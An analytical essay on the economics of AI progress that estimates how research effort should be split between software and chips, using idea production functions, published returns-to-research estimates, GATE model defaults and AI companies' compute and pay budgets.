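Software and hardware are also both used for training and inference, and better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for either. Cunningham and colleagues suggest writing effective AI labour as C^γ·K, where C is capability and K is inference compute. They put γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3 when C is e^ECI, although this estimate combines two older studies with different tasks and models. Since e^ECI scales with training compute to the power of about 6.5, AI labour has an exponent of about 1 to 2 on training compute and exactly 1 on inference compute.

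With these numbers, a company that doubles all its hardware multiplies its AI labour by 4 to 8. A method that halves the compute needed for training, but not for inference, multiplies AI labour by only 2 to 4. Hardware then has an exponent of 2 to 3 and software an exponent of 1 to 2, even though the company measures software as algorithmic efficiency. The exponents are equal only if inference algorithms improve by the same proportion as training algorithms. A fair comparison of α and β therefore has to measure software across the same uses of compute as hardware.

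### How fast software and compute have grown

Estimates of yearly software progress differ by a factor of ten or more. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of 3 times a year for pretraining, from Ho and others in 2024. For the whole training process, they list 3.5 times, from Whitfill and others in 2025, and 10 times, from Ho in 2026, which is a best guess with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates close to 3 or 4, including one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

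The main difficulty is that companies seldom disclose training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, measures software progress both by the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and by the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute. Individual comparisons give very different results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If software improved fivefold every month, a year's progress would be 5^12, or about 240 million times.

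Some large estimates describe a different quantity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Models that catch up can learn from the outputs of larger models, a method called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the compute. Distillation does not let a developer go beyond the larger model with the same compute, so estimates of S for the leading models should leave out gains like this apparent 33-fold one.

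The figures for compute are more consistent. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year in training compute since 2010, close to Epoch AI's 5 times for frontier language models. Other measures of computing grow at different rates and can't simply replace training compute. The computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending, which covers running models as well as training them, grows 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI.

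The ECI provides a rough check. Its highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. With an exponent of 6.5, this implies that effective compute grew about 8.6-fold a year, well short of the 50-fold growth expected from 5 times more compute and 10 times better software. The exponent may be too high if some of the gain attributed to compute came from better software. Compute may also have grown more slowly than its long-term trend. Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, most of the 8.6-fold rise would be software progress.

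More recent evidence suggests that software progress has sped up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic that found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Globaia's summary adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and that including other companies' models lowers the speed-up to 1.4. If software had been improving 3-fold a year and compute 5-fold, a doubled pace would require software to improve about 45-fold a year, while a speed-up of 1.4 would require about 9-fold. Estimates of software progress are therefore very sensitive to small changes in the measured pace of capabilities.

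### Software's share of past progress

Equal exponents make it simple to divide past progress between software and compute. In logarithms, the growth of output is α times the growth of software plus β times the growth of compute. If α = β, the exponents cancel, and software's share is:

software share = ln a / (ln a + ln b)

Here a is the factor by which software improves in a year and b is the factor by which compute grows. If software improves 6.3-fold and compute grows 4.5-fold, the share is 1.84 / (1.84 + 1.50), or 55%. With compute growing 5-fold, the published estimates give these shares:

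| Yearly software progress | Software's share of progress |
|---|---|
| 2-fold, the low end of Ho's interval | 30% |
| 3-fold, the 2024 estimate for pretraining | 41% |
| 10-fold, Ho's best guess | 59% |
| 50-fold, the high end of Ho's interval | 71% |

The evidence therefore does not settle whether software or compute has contributed more. The shares also refer to growth in the logarithm of effective compute. In the 55% example, effective compute grew 28-fold in a year, while software alone would have raised it 6.3-fold.

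An input's share of past progress shouldn't determine where to spend the next dollar, because the share depends on how much each input happened to grow. If a company had bought no extra compute that year, software's share would have been 100% with exactly the same exponents. The share also leaves out cost. Suppose the 6.3-fold improvement in software took $9 billion of research and the 4.5-fold growth in compute took $3 billion. Software would have produced 55% of the progress, but each doubling of software would have cost about $3.4 billion, compared with $1.4 billion for each doubling of compute.

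Even those costs are averages over the year. The next doubling of software may cost more if researchers have already made the easiest improvements, and the next doubling of compute may cost more if chips are scarce. Some research spending goes to compute for experiments, so the share credited to software depends partly on hardware.

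## From research effort to better software and better chips

A research budget pays for people's time, and those people improve software or chips, which usually gets harder as the easiest improvements run out. The 70/30 examples skipped this step by assuming that one unit of effort produces one unit of input. Without that assumption, the best split also depends on a second pair of exponents, which describe how effort turns into better software or better chips. These multiply the output-level exponents α and β.

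### The idea production function

Economists usually model research with a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, which they call an idea production function. For software it is:

growth rate of S = θ · X^λ · S^φ

- X is research effort on software, such as the number of researchers.
- λ measures how much more effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers makes software improve about 1.41 times as fast. Values below 1 reflect duplicated work.
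- φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is −0.5, software that is twice as good improves about 1.41 times more slowly with the same effort, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.
- θ is a constant.

Chip quality, h, follows the same formula with its own research effort and values of θ, λ and φ. Its exponent in the output equation is β, the same as for hardware as a whole.

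Some publications put a minus sign in front of φ, which makes their parameter positive. The formulas below use |φ|, the absolute value of φ.

### What a permanent rise in effort achieves

Suppose software improves at a steady rate g. Setting the growth rate to g and solving for S gives:

S^|φ| = (θ/g) · X^λ

S = (θ/g)^(1/|φ|) · X^(r_S), where r_S = λ/|φ|

In the long run, software is proportional to research effort on software raised to the power r_S, the returns to software research. The same steps show that chip quality is proportional to research effort on chips raised to the power r_H.

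If λ = 0.4 and φ = −0.4, then r_S = 1. Suppose a developer permanently raises its effort by 1%. Software at first improves 0.4% faster (say, at 50.2% a year instead of 50%). As software moves ahead of the path it would have followed, each 1% of lead slows its growth by 0.4%. Once the lead reaches 1%, the two effects cancel, so growth returns to its old rate and the lead stays at 1%.

This also means that effort has to keep growing for progress to continue at a steady rate. Davidson and colleagues explain that in the standard growth model, productivity grows at r times the rate of population growth. An input with a higher r needs slower growth in effort to improve at the same rate.

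### The exponents on research effort

Substituting both long-run results into the output equation, with the number of chips fixed, shows how AI output depends on research effort:

Y ∝ X_S^(α·r_S) · X_H^(β·r_H)

This is another Cobb-Douglas function, so the earlier share rule applies with new exponents. The best share of research effort for software is:

s* = α·r_S / (α·r_S + β·r_H)

If α = β, r_S = 1 and r_H = 5, software should get 1/6 of research effort, or 17%, and chips should get 83%. With the earlier exponents of 0.7 for software and 0.3 for hardware, software should get 32%, compared with 70% when one unit of effort produced one unit of either input.

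The best share does not depend on how software is measured, as long as α and r_S refer to the same measure. Any change of measure that lowers α raises r_S by the same factor.

An appendix to the slides by Davidson and colleagues covers a similar case, in which productivity combines two sectors, each with its own idea production function. Long-run growth is the sum of the two sectors' contributions, each equal to the sector's exponent times its r times the growth of the research workforce. They add that the best ratio of researchers between the sectors is constant when the sectors combine in Cobb-Douglas form.

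A bad split of researchers between software and hardware reduces output more when returns to research are large. With α = β = 1, r_S = 1 and r_H = 5, the exponents on effort add up to 6, and dividing researchers equally would cut long-run output by 77% compared with the best split. Idling about 22% of the researchers and dividing the rest in the best proportion would cut it by the same amount.

### Returns to chip research

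The evidence on chips comes mostly from Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news article about an earlier version of the study, puts the semiconductor industry's decline in research productivity at about 6.8% a year.

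These figures give a rough estimate of r_H. Density that doubles every two years grows about 35% a year in logarithms. If progress was steady while each researcher's contribution fell by 6.8% a year, the number of researchers must have grown at about the same rate. Since the input grows r times as fast as effort, r_H is about 35/6.8, or 5.1. Davidson and colleagues use 5 and cite the same research.

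A high r_H is compatible with the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. The 18-fold rise in researchers took about four decades, during which density doubled about 20 times. On this evidence, doubling research effort eventually yields about five doublings of density.

Transistor density differs from calculations per chip, so the exponent could differ for AI hardware. In 2023, Tom Davidson used data on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022 to estimate it at 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, which is close to the estimate from transistor density. Both estimates are based on the assumption that the counted research effort produced all the improvement. If uncounted effort, such as research at equipment suppliers, grew faster than counted effort, the true r_H would be lower.

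### Returns to software research

The best data on software research come from chess. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update raises its playing strength. The researchers converted these gains into equivalent amounts of extra computing time, using the known relationship between computing time and strength. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes.

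Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the paper, reports an r of about 0.83 for Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15, so the range within two standard errors is about 0.5 to 1.1. The computing time that software saves is close to algorithmic efficiency, the measure that makes α equal to β. But chess programs are far simpler than language models, and the count of tests reflects computing as well as people.

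The researchers also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and programs that solve logic problems. For each they had only an average rate of software progress, which they compared with the number of people publishing relevant papers. With one data point per field, they started from a broad range of possible values for r and updated it. All four median estimates were above 1, but none was significantly above it. The computer vision data measure training efficiency, whereas the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a system needs to learn, so the four values of r do not measure quite the same thing.

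Davidson and colleagues use 0.825 for Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. The uncertainty between them matters less for the split than it might seem:

| Source of the returns | r_S | r_H | Software's share of research effort if α = β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish and Moore's law | 0.83 | 5 | 14% |
| Round numbers | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Other software and Moore's law | 1.3 | 5 | 21% |

If the true share were 21% and a planner chose 17%, long-run output would be only about 3% lower. The difference between 0.83 and 1.3 matters much more once AI systems do the research themselves, because better AI can then speed up further research.

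### Returns per researcher and per dollar

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI automation could affect the world economy, uses default values that look quite different, with a ratio of λ to |φ| of 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software. They differ mainly because GATE measures effort in dollars.

To set the defaults, Epoch AI started from the Stockfish estimate of λ, about 0.4 for research labour, and used it for chips as well. It multiplied this by 0.35 to get 0.14, assuming that a 1% rise in spending increases research labour by only 0.35%, since some of the extra money may go to higher salaries. For |φ|, it divided 0.4 by returns per researcher of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, which gives 0.0769 and 0.32. One table in the GATE paper gives software's λ as 0.0625, apparently by mistake, since the text and the other calculations use 0.14.

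| GATE default | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Returns per researcher | 5.2 | 1.25 |
| λ, per dollar | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Size of φ | 0.0769 | 0.32 |
| Returns per dollar | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| Best share of research, if α = β | 81% | 19% |

The factor of 0.35 cancels, so software's best share is 19% whether a planner counts researchers or dollars. Pairing GATE's 1.8 for hardware with an r_S of 1 would put software's share at 36%, but that calculation mixes returns per dollar with returns per researcher.

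If effort is measured in dollars, the model can also include buying chips. Spending 1% more on chips buys about 1% more of them in the long run, so the exponent on chip spending is β. With α = β and GATE's returns to research, the best split of the budget is about 13% for software research, 56% for chip research and 31% for buying chips.

GATE estimates that actual spending at the start of 2025 was $5 billion a year on software research, $100 billion on hardware research and $200 billion on computing equipment. Software therefore received about 5% of research spending, well below 19%. At those levels, another dollar of software research would raise long-run output about 4.8 times as much as another dollar of hardware research, even though hardware research has the larger exponent.

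The spending figures are too rough to settle the question. Epoch AI arrived at $5 billion by assuming 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, an estimate that leaves out computing for experiments. The $100 billion is an extrapolation from the research budgets of a few large companies, such as Intel, and much of it goes to chips unrelated to AI.

### How long the gains take

Returns to research describe the long run, and in this model the long run can be very long. Suppose effort on an input rises permanently by 1%, and let x be the resulting percentage lead over the old path. The lead grows at a rate of g·(λ − |φ|·x) a year, so it grows fastest at the start and slows as it approaches r. Solving for the lead after t years gives:

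response after t years = r · (1 − e^(−|φ|·g·t))

The formula assumes that, before the 1% increase, effort was already growing fast enough to keep the input improving at rate g.

GATE's default g is 70% a year for software and 27.5% for hardware. Software reaches half its long-run gain after about 3 years, by which time it has improved 8.7-fold. Hardware takes about 33 years to reach half of its gain, by which time it has improved about 8,200-fold. Hardware's r is large mainly because its φ is close to zero, so progress makes further progress only slightly harder. A lead in chip quality therefore keeps growing for decades, but slowly.

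The table uses returns per researcher of 1.25 and 5.2 and assumes α = β. Its last two columns apply the share rule to the responses at each date, for a planner who cares only about output in that year. The final column assumes, for illustration, that chip research takes three years to affect the chips in use. The shares are approximate because a large shift of effort would also change the growth rates.

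| Years after the change | Rise in software from 1% more effort | Rise in chip quality from 1% more effort | Software's best share | Software's best share with a three-year chip delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.11% | 70% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.61% | 0.32% | 66% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.84% | 0.52% | 62% | 80% |
| 10 | 1.12% | 0.99% | 53% | 61% |
| 20 | 1.24% | 1.79% | 41% | 44% |
| Long run | 1.25% | 5.2% | 19% | 19% |

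Software research gives the larger gain for the first 12 years, and chip research does after that. If software instead improved 3-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, both published estimates, chip research would begin to give the larger gain after eight to nine years.

The date of the reversal is much less certain than the long-run ranking. Over short periods the response is close to λ·g·t, so it depends heavily on λ and hardly at all on r. But when effort and chip quality both grow steadily, we can estimate only r, the ratio of their growth rates. Estimating λ separately requires data in which effort speeds up or slows down, and GATE takes its λ for chips from an estimate for a chess program. If λ for chip research were 1, the top of GATE's range, and r_H were still 5.2, chip research would overtake software research within a few months instead of 12 years.

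Most planners care about more than a single year. For someone who values percentage gains in output in every future year and discounts them at rate d, the exponents r in the share rule become:

r · |φ|·g / (|φ|·g + d)

With GATE's default discount rate of 5% a year, software's best share of research effort is 40%. At 20%, which might suit a company in a fast-moving market, it is 57%. Software and chips get equal shares at a discount rate of about 11%. A three-year delay for chips raises software's share to 43% at the 5% rate and 71% at the 20% rate.

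Physical limits are another reason to doubt the 19% figure. GATE sets a ceiling on each technology, and growth slows as the technology approaches it. By default, hardware can become 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and software 10,000 times. Hardware would cover most of the distance to its ceiling, on a logarithmic scale, before a permanent rise in effort produced half of its long-run gain. Software's ceiling is also close, since growth of 70% a year would reach it in about 13 years without any slowdown. Epoch AI describes the software ceiling as highly speculative and lets users choose anything from 50 to 100 million.

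### Chip design, factories and the chips already in use

Better software can run on every chip a developer already owns, but a better chip design helps only after somebody manufactures the chip and a customer installs it. In GATE, hardware research therefore improves new purchases but not the existing stock. Chips also wear out, and GATE's default is a loss of 30% of the stock each year, based on failures among 18,688 graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer.

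The delay depends on how fast the stock of chips is growing. If the stock grows at a continuous rate n and loses a fraction δ each year, then t years after new chips become 1% better, the average chip in use has improved by 1 − e^(−(n+δ)·t) per cent. The capacity of all AI chips sold grew about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which makes n about 0.96. At that rate, the stock gets about 72% of the benefit within a year, because most of the computing capacity in use is new. If the stock stopped growing, it would get 26% in the first year.

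Building a factory can make the wait longer. The GATE paper cites a study of 635 chip factory projects between 1990 and 2020, in which the time from the start of construction to production averaged between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region. A new design that existing factories can make avoids this wait, but one that needs a new manufacturing process may not. Designing and testing the chip takes additional time, so the table's delay of three years is plausible for some chip research, though the right figure varies with the project.

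Epoch AI's GATE model also makes it more expensive to expand computing quickly. Its costs rise with roughly the fourth power of the rate of investment, so doubling spending on chips at short notice buys much less than twice as much computing. Davidson and colleagues say their model leaves out time to build and these adjustment costs, which makes it better suited to long-run questions than to short-run ones.

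### Who is dividing the effort

The estimates of r describe whole fields or, in the case of Stockfish, a single open project. A particular organisation may get a smaller return from its own effort, and many organisations can work on only software or only hardware.

An AI laboratory that buys its chips from another company mostly has to decide how to split its budget between software research and more chips. With GATE's returns per dollar and α = β, about 30% of that budget should go to software research in the long run. This assumes that the laboratory's software depends only on its own research. If it does a fifth of the field's research and all the results spread freely, spending 1% more on research raises the field's effort by only 0.2%, and the best share falls to about 8%. Its rivals would also get the same improvement free, so it would have even less reason to spend. A laboratory that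 can keep its discoveries secret has more reason to spend on research.

A chip company's choice between better designs and more production depends heavily on its time horizon. With GATE's defaults, 1% more research effort raises chip quality by 0.52% after five years, a tenth of the long-run gain. A company that expects to earn its money back in five years should therefore do much less research than the long-run figure, r_H = 5.2, would justify. It also shares the benefit with its customers, who get more computing for their money.

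A government can count the benefits to everyone and wait longer for them. GATE's standard version similarly has a single planner choose investment for the whole economy, and an optional setting reduces research spending to reflect the benefits that private investors can't capture. With the defaults above, a government with a 5% discount rate would put about 60% of research effort into chips. But people are harder to move between fields than money, since an expert in chip manufacturing can't easily become a machine learning researcher. A government that wants to spend more on chip research may first have to pay for training, and the extra years before the new engineers start work would favour software a little more.

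## Estimating the exponents on researchers and compute

The parameter r_S measures the returns to software research effort as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of that effort comes from researchers (L) and how much from computing for experiments (E). At the research level, where the output is software progress, the two combine as L^(1−κ) · E^κ, where κ is the research compute exponent. Estimates of κ range from about 0.2 to more than 0.8. If a laboratory doubled its experimental compute without hiring anyone, its research input would rise by 15% if κ were 0.2 and by 74% if κ were 0.8.

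### Reading an exponent from a budget

Most estimates of κ rely on spending data. Suppose a laboratory pays w for a researcher and p for a unit of compute. The gain from another dollar is an input's exponent divided by current spending on it, and a laboratory that minimises its costs makes the two gains equal:

(1−κ)/(w·L) = κ/(p·E)

Solving for κ gives:

κ = p·E / (w·L + p·E)

If a laboratory minimises its costs, the exponent on compute, κ, equals compute's share of its research budget. Such a laboratory has a κ of 0.6 if it spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on researchers. This method can estimate κ without measuring research output.

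Cunningham and colleagues prove this result for any research function with constant returns to scale, not just for Cobb-Douglas. In the general case, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity at the current mix of inputs. They argue that assuming constant returns loses no generality, because research input is an index without units of its own, and the exponent λ on research effort can account for any other returns to scale. If a company misjudges its needs, its spending still reflects what its managers believe each input is worth.

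The method works only if a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at a steady price and its accounts separate research from everything else, but AI companies meet neither condition.

Economists who lack a breakdown of spending can estimate capital's share from an industry's payroll and its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other industries. They have to assume that markets are competitive, so that firms earn just enough to pay for labour and capital. Capital's share is then the fraction of value added that doesn't go to payroll.

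### The payroll of American research firms

Douglas and Verstyuk took this second route and estimated κ at 0.20. Their model is Y = A·K^κ·L^(1−κ), where Y is AI progress, K is the country's stock of computing, L is the number of people in relevant jobs and A is a scale factor. In 2017, pay made up about 80% of the value added by American firms in "scientific research and development services", which leaves 20% for capital. The same calculation for the whole economy gives capital 45%. Because some of the 20% goes to energy and other inputs, Douglas and Verstyuk think 0.20 may be an upper bound.

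To estimate K, they divided yearly investment in computers by the price of computing power and allowed for depreciation. To estimate L, they used census counts of computer scientists and systems analysts. They then compared the model's predictions with six measures of AI progress, fitting only the average height of each curve. The table gives R², the share of the variation in each measure that the model accounts for.

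| Measure of AI progress | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents per year | 25 | 0.93 |
| AI papers per year | 26 | 0.88 |
| Ratings of chess programs | 22 | 0.79 |
| Combined index of benchmark records | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling benchmark | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image classification benchmark | 12 | 0.66 |

The fits are fairly good for a model with one adjustable number per measure, but they only weakly test the value 0.20. The inputs and the measures all rise over long periods, so other exponents could also fit fairly well. Douglas and Verstyuk mainly compare their curve with a doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law.

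They also use the exponent to explain why papers and patents double about every ten years when computing doubles every two. A fifth of the growth rate of computing does give a doubling every ten years, but only if the workforce, which has the larger exponent, doesn't grow. If the number of computer scientists grew by, say, 3% a year, papers would double every seven or eight years in the model.

The combined benchmark index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the model predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that this is because they assumed AI used a constant fraction of all computing, when the fraction was probably rising. Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. They cite research which found that the compute used to train milestone models doubled every six months over the same period. With an exponent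 of 0.2, that would make output double every 2.5 years, which matches the index. So an exponent of 0.2 can fit the benchmark data, but only with a different series for compute.

A bigger problem is that scientific research services include biology laboratories and social science institutes, most of which don't need thousands of chips. The industry's payroll share is therefore weak evidence about the share at a company that trains language models.

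Value added also leaves out rented computing, which national accounts treat as a purchase from another industry. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, spent $142 million on compute for research and development (R&D) and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It rents all of its R&D compute from cloud providers, as Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. If a research firm had only these two costs and made no profit, its value added would be $48 million, all of it pay, and the payroll method would give an exponent of zero on compute. Using compute's share of the firm's budget instead would give 0.75.

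### Regressions on vision models

Another way to find κ is to collect data on many research projects and estimate how results vary with compute and staff. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) did this for deep learning models that process images. For image classification, one version of the regression gave exponents of 0.111 on compute and 0.246 on human capital, a measure of the researchers' contribution, and a second version gave 0.140 and 0.350.

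These exponents add up to less than 1, but κ depends only on their ratio. Dividing the exponent on compute by the sum gives a κ of 0.31 in the first version and 0.29 in the second. For object detection, where a model must locate things in an image as well as name them, the implied share for compute was about ten percentage points higher. The paper reports that capital's share is generally below 20% in other areas of American science and engineering, which is further evidence that an average for all research firms is too low for AI.

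Douglas and Verstyuk avoid regressions of this kind because managers don't choose inputs at random, a well-known source of bias. A team that has found a promising method will probably get more chips and more people, so the estimated exponents on those inputs include part of the method's effect. The exponent on compute may be too high if a team can add chips faster than it can hire. The data also come from image models built before companies began spending billions of dollars a year on language models, when the mix of inputs may have been quite different.

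### Asking how much slower research would be

People who know AI research can also estimate κ by imagining a laboratory with much less compute. One guess from online debates about AI progress, based partly on informal polls, is that researchers at leading companies would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of their compute, once they had adapted. A tenfold cut reduces research input by a factor of 10^κ, so:

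κ = log10(2.5) ≈ 0.4

The exponent on researchers is then 0.6. The estimate depends quite a lot on the guessed slowdown. A twofold slowdown would imply a κ of 0.30, a threefold slowdown 0.48, and a fivefold slowdown 0.70.

The growth rates used in the same debates were about 4-fold a year for compute and 1.6-fold a year for labour. At these rates, compute adds 0.4 × ln 4 ≈ 0.55 a year to the logarithm of research input, and labour adds 0.6 × ln 1.6 ≈ 0.28. Compute therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in research input, although it has the smaller exponent.

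The figure of 1.6 for labour assumes that the workforce doubles each year but gets only 2^0.7 ≈ 1.6 times as much work done, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's effort. The exponent of 0.6 applies to the amount of work done, so the exponent on the number of researchers is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, almost the same as compute's 0.4. A company that hires researchers at a fixed wage should then spend about 49% of its research budget on compute, not 40%.

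No leading company has tried working with a tenth of its compute, so there is no data to check the guess against. A cut that large may also be a poor guide to the effect of small changes. If compute and researchers are complements, meaning each is hard to replace with the other, output falls faster than the formula predicts as compute becomes scarce. An estimate based on a tenfold cut would then overstate the exponent on compute at the current mix.

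### What AI companies spend

The best data on research budgets come from a few AI companies. The table shows compute's share of combined spending on compute and pay, calculated from the spending figures. Since κ concerns experiments, the last column excludes the estimated cost of final training runs for released models.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Pay | Compute's share | Share without final training runs |
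|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, compute labelled as research | $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 59% | 59% |
| OpenAI, 2024, all R&D compute | $5.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 88% | 87% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% | 70% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% | 69% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at least 59% | unknown |

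The OpenAI pay figure and the smaller figure for its compute come from press reports. The larger compute figure is an estimate that Denain and Wu use. They estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The two OpenAI rows probably differ because OpenAI counted much of its experimental work as training.

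MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026, so their figures are more reliable. But the cost of one MiniMax model, Hailuo 02, could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, which would put the company's share in the last column between about 62% and 72%. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only computing bought from other companies and omits the cost of its own servers, so its share is probably too low.

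Pay is harder to measure than compute. The figures for the two Chinese companies cover all staff, including salespeople and managers. If only half of pay went to researchers, both companies' shares in the last column would rise to about 82%. OpenAI's salary figures leave out equity, which makes up much of what AI researchers earn. A fuller estimate for OpenAI counts only research staff, includes their equity and a wider range of R&D compute, and gives compute a share of about 75%. Averaging that with the simple estimate of 59% gives a κ of 0.67, a value that appears often in work on AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and others that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models.

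On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. For compute to make up 67% of combined spending on compute and research staff, Anthropic would have had to spend about $2.9 billion on research staff in that half. For compute to make up 20%, it would have had to spend about $24 billion on staff, well above its revenue of $16.3 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though that includes compute for serving customers.

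These budgets are an imperfect guide to κ for two reasons. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing than it has, so a chip used for research could earn money elsewhere. Its true cost is therefore higher than its recorded cost. If the true cost were double, a measured compute share of 67% would correspond to a κ of 0.80. Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its current mix partly reflects what it expected more than a year ago.

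AI agents make labour and compute harder to separate. When an agent writes code for an experiment, it does a researcher's job, but the cost appears under compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose a company spends $70 million on compute and $30 million on pay, and a fifth of the compute spending runs agents that work as researchers. Counting that $14 million as labour lowers κ from 0.70 to 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of research budgets goes to running AI systems, so nobody outside the companies can make this correction.

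### What growth rates can add

Growth accounting combines the exponents with growth rates to find the returns to software research. If software has been improving at a steady rate, then:

r_S = g_S / (κ·g_E + (1−κ)·g_L)

g_S, g_E and g_L are the yearly logarithmic growth rates of software, experimental compute and researchers. For OpenAI between late 2022 and 2025, the estimates are about 1.3 for g_E (3.7-fold a year) and about 0.85 for g_L (2.3-fold). g_S is about 1.1 (3-fold). With κ = 0.67, research input grows by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 a year, which makes r_S about 0.96.

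This calculation uses κ but can't estimate it. The value of 0.67 comes from OpenAI's budget, and any other value would fit the same growth rates with a slightly different r_S:

| κ | Yearly growth of research input | r_S | Long-run software gain from 1% more researchers | Long-run software gain from 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6-fold | 1.17 | 0.94% | 0.23% |
| 0.4 | 2.8-fold | 1.07 | 0.64% | 0.43% |
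| 0.67 | 3.2-fold | 0.96 | 0.32% | 0.64% |
| 0.8 | 3.4-fold | 0.91 | 0.18% | 0.73% |

Compute and staff have grown at fairly similar rates, so r_S changes little from row to row. But the gain from adding researchers alone falls by a factor of five, which matters a lot once AI systems can supply the labour. Cunningham and colleagues use a growth rate of about 3-fold a year for both researchers and experimental compute. Because the two rates are equal, κ drops out of the formula, and their r_S is 1 whatever the budget shares.

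Separating the two exponents would take a period in which compute and staff grew at very different speeds, and there has been little of that in the short history of large AI companies. The growth rates are also flawed. The 1.3 for compute is measured in dollars, and a dollar buys more computing each year. If performance per dollar rose 1.49-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for AI chips, g_E would be about 1.7 and r_S would fall to 0.78 at a κ of 0.67. Ignoring outside research causes an error in the other direction. OpenAI benefits from ideas that academics publish, and academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so counting them would lower the growth of research input and raise r_S.

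### A ninefold disagreement

Estimates of κ based on judgement differ sharply from those based on budgets. In another online exchange, a commenter guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times as much research output from doubling its researchers and 1.18 times as much from doubling its chips. These guesses imply exponents of log2(1.5) ≈ 0.58 for researchers and log2(1.18) ≈ 0.24 for compute. Their ratio is about 2.5, which corresponds to a κ of 0.29. A cost-minimising company would then spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute, but the commenter put the actual spending ratio at about 0.28, roughly a ninth of that.

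A reply to the commenter cited OpenAI's 2024 figures of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. That ratio of 0.7 shrinks the gap to about 3.5-fold. The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, excluding final training runs, give ratios of about 0.44 and a gap of five- to sixfold. Using Denain and Wu's broader estimate of OpenAI's experimental compute widens the gap to about sixteenfold. The size of the gap depends heavily on the accounting, but in every case the companies spend much more on compute than the guesses would justify.

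Waste seems unlikely to be the whole reason companies spend so much of their research budgets on compute. If κ were really 0.29, a company that spent 78% of its research budget on compute would get only as much research done as one that wasted 42% of its budget and divided the rest correctly. Small errors in the split reduce output very little, but one this large would give a big advantage to any competitor that avoided it. Yet MiniMax and Z.ai, which are much smaller than OpenAI and work in a different country, have split their budgets in a similar way.

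Limits on hiring are more plausible. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Finding, training and managing that many new people takes up existing researchers' time, which the new employees' salaries don't include. If each additional researcher costs twice their pay, the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai imply a κ of about 0.53 instead of 0.70, and at three times their pay, about 0.43. The cost would have to reach five or six times pay to close the whole gap for these two companies.

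Companies may also buy compute for reasons that have little to do with current research. They may be stockpiling chips for a time when AI systems can do more of the work, or getting some of their compute at non-market prices through partnerships with cloud providers, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Either practice would raise compute's share of spending above κ.

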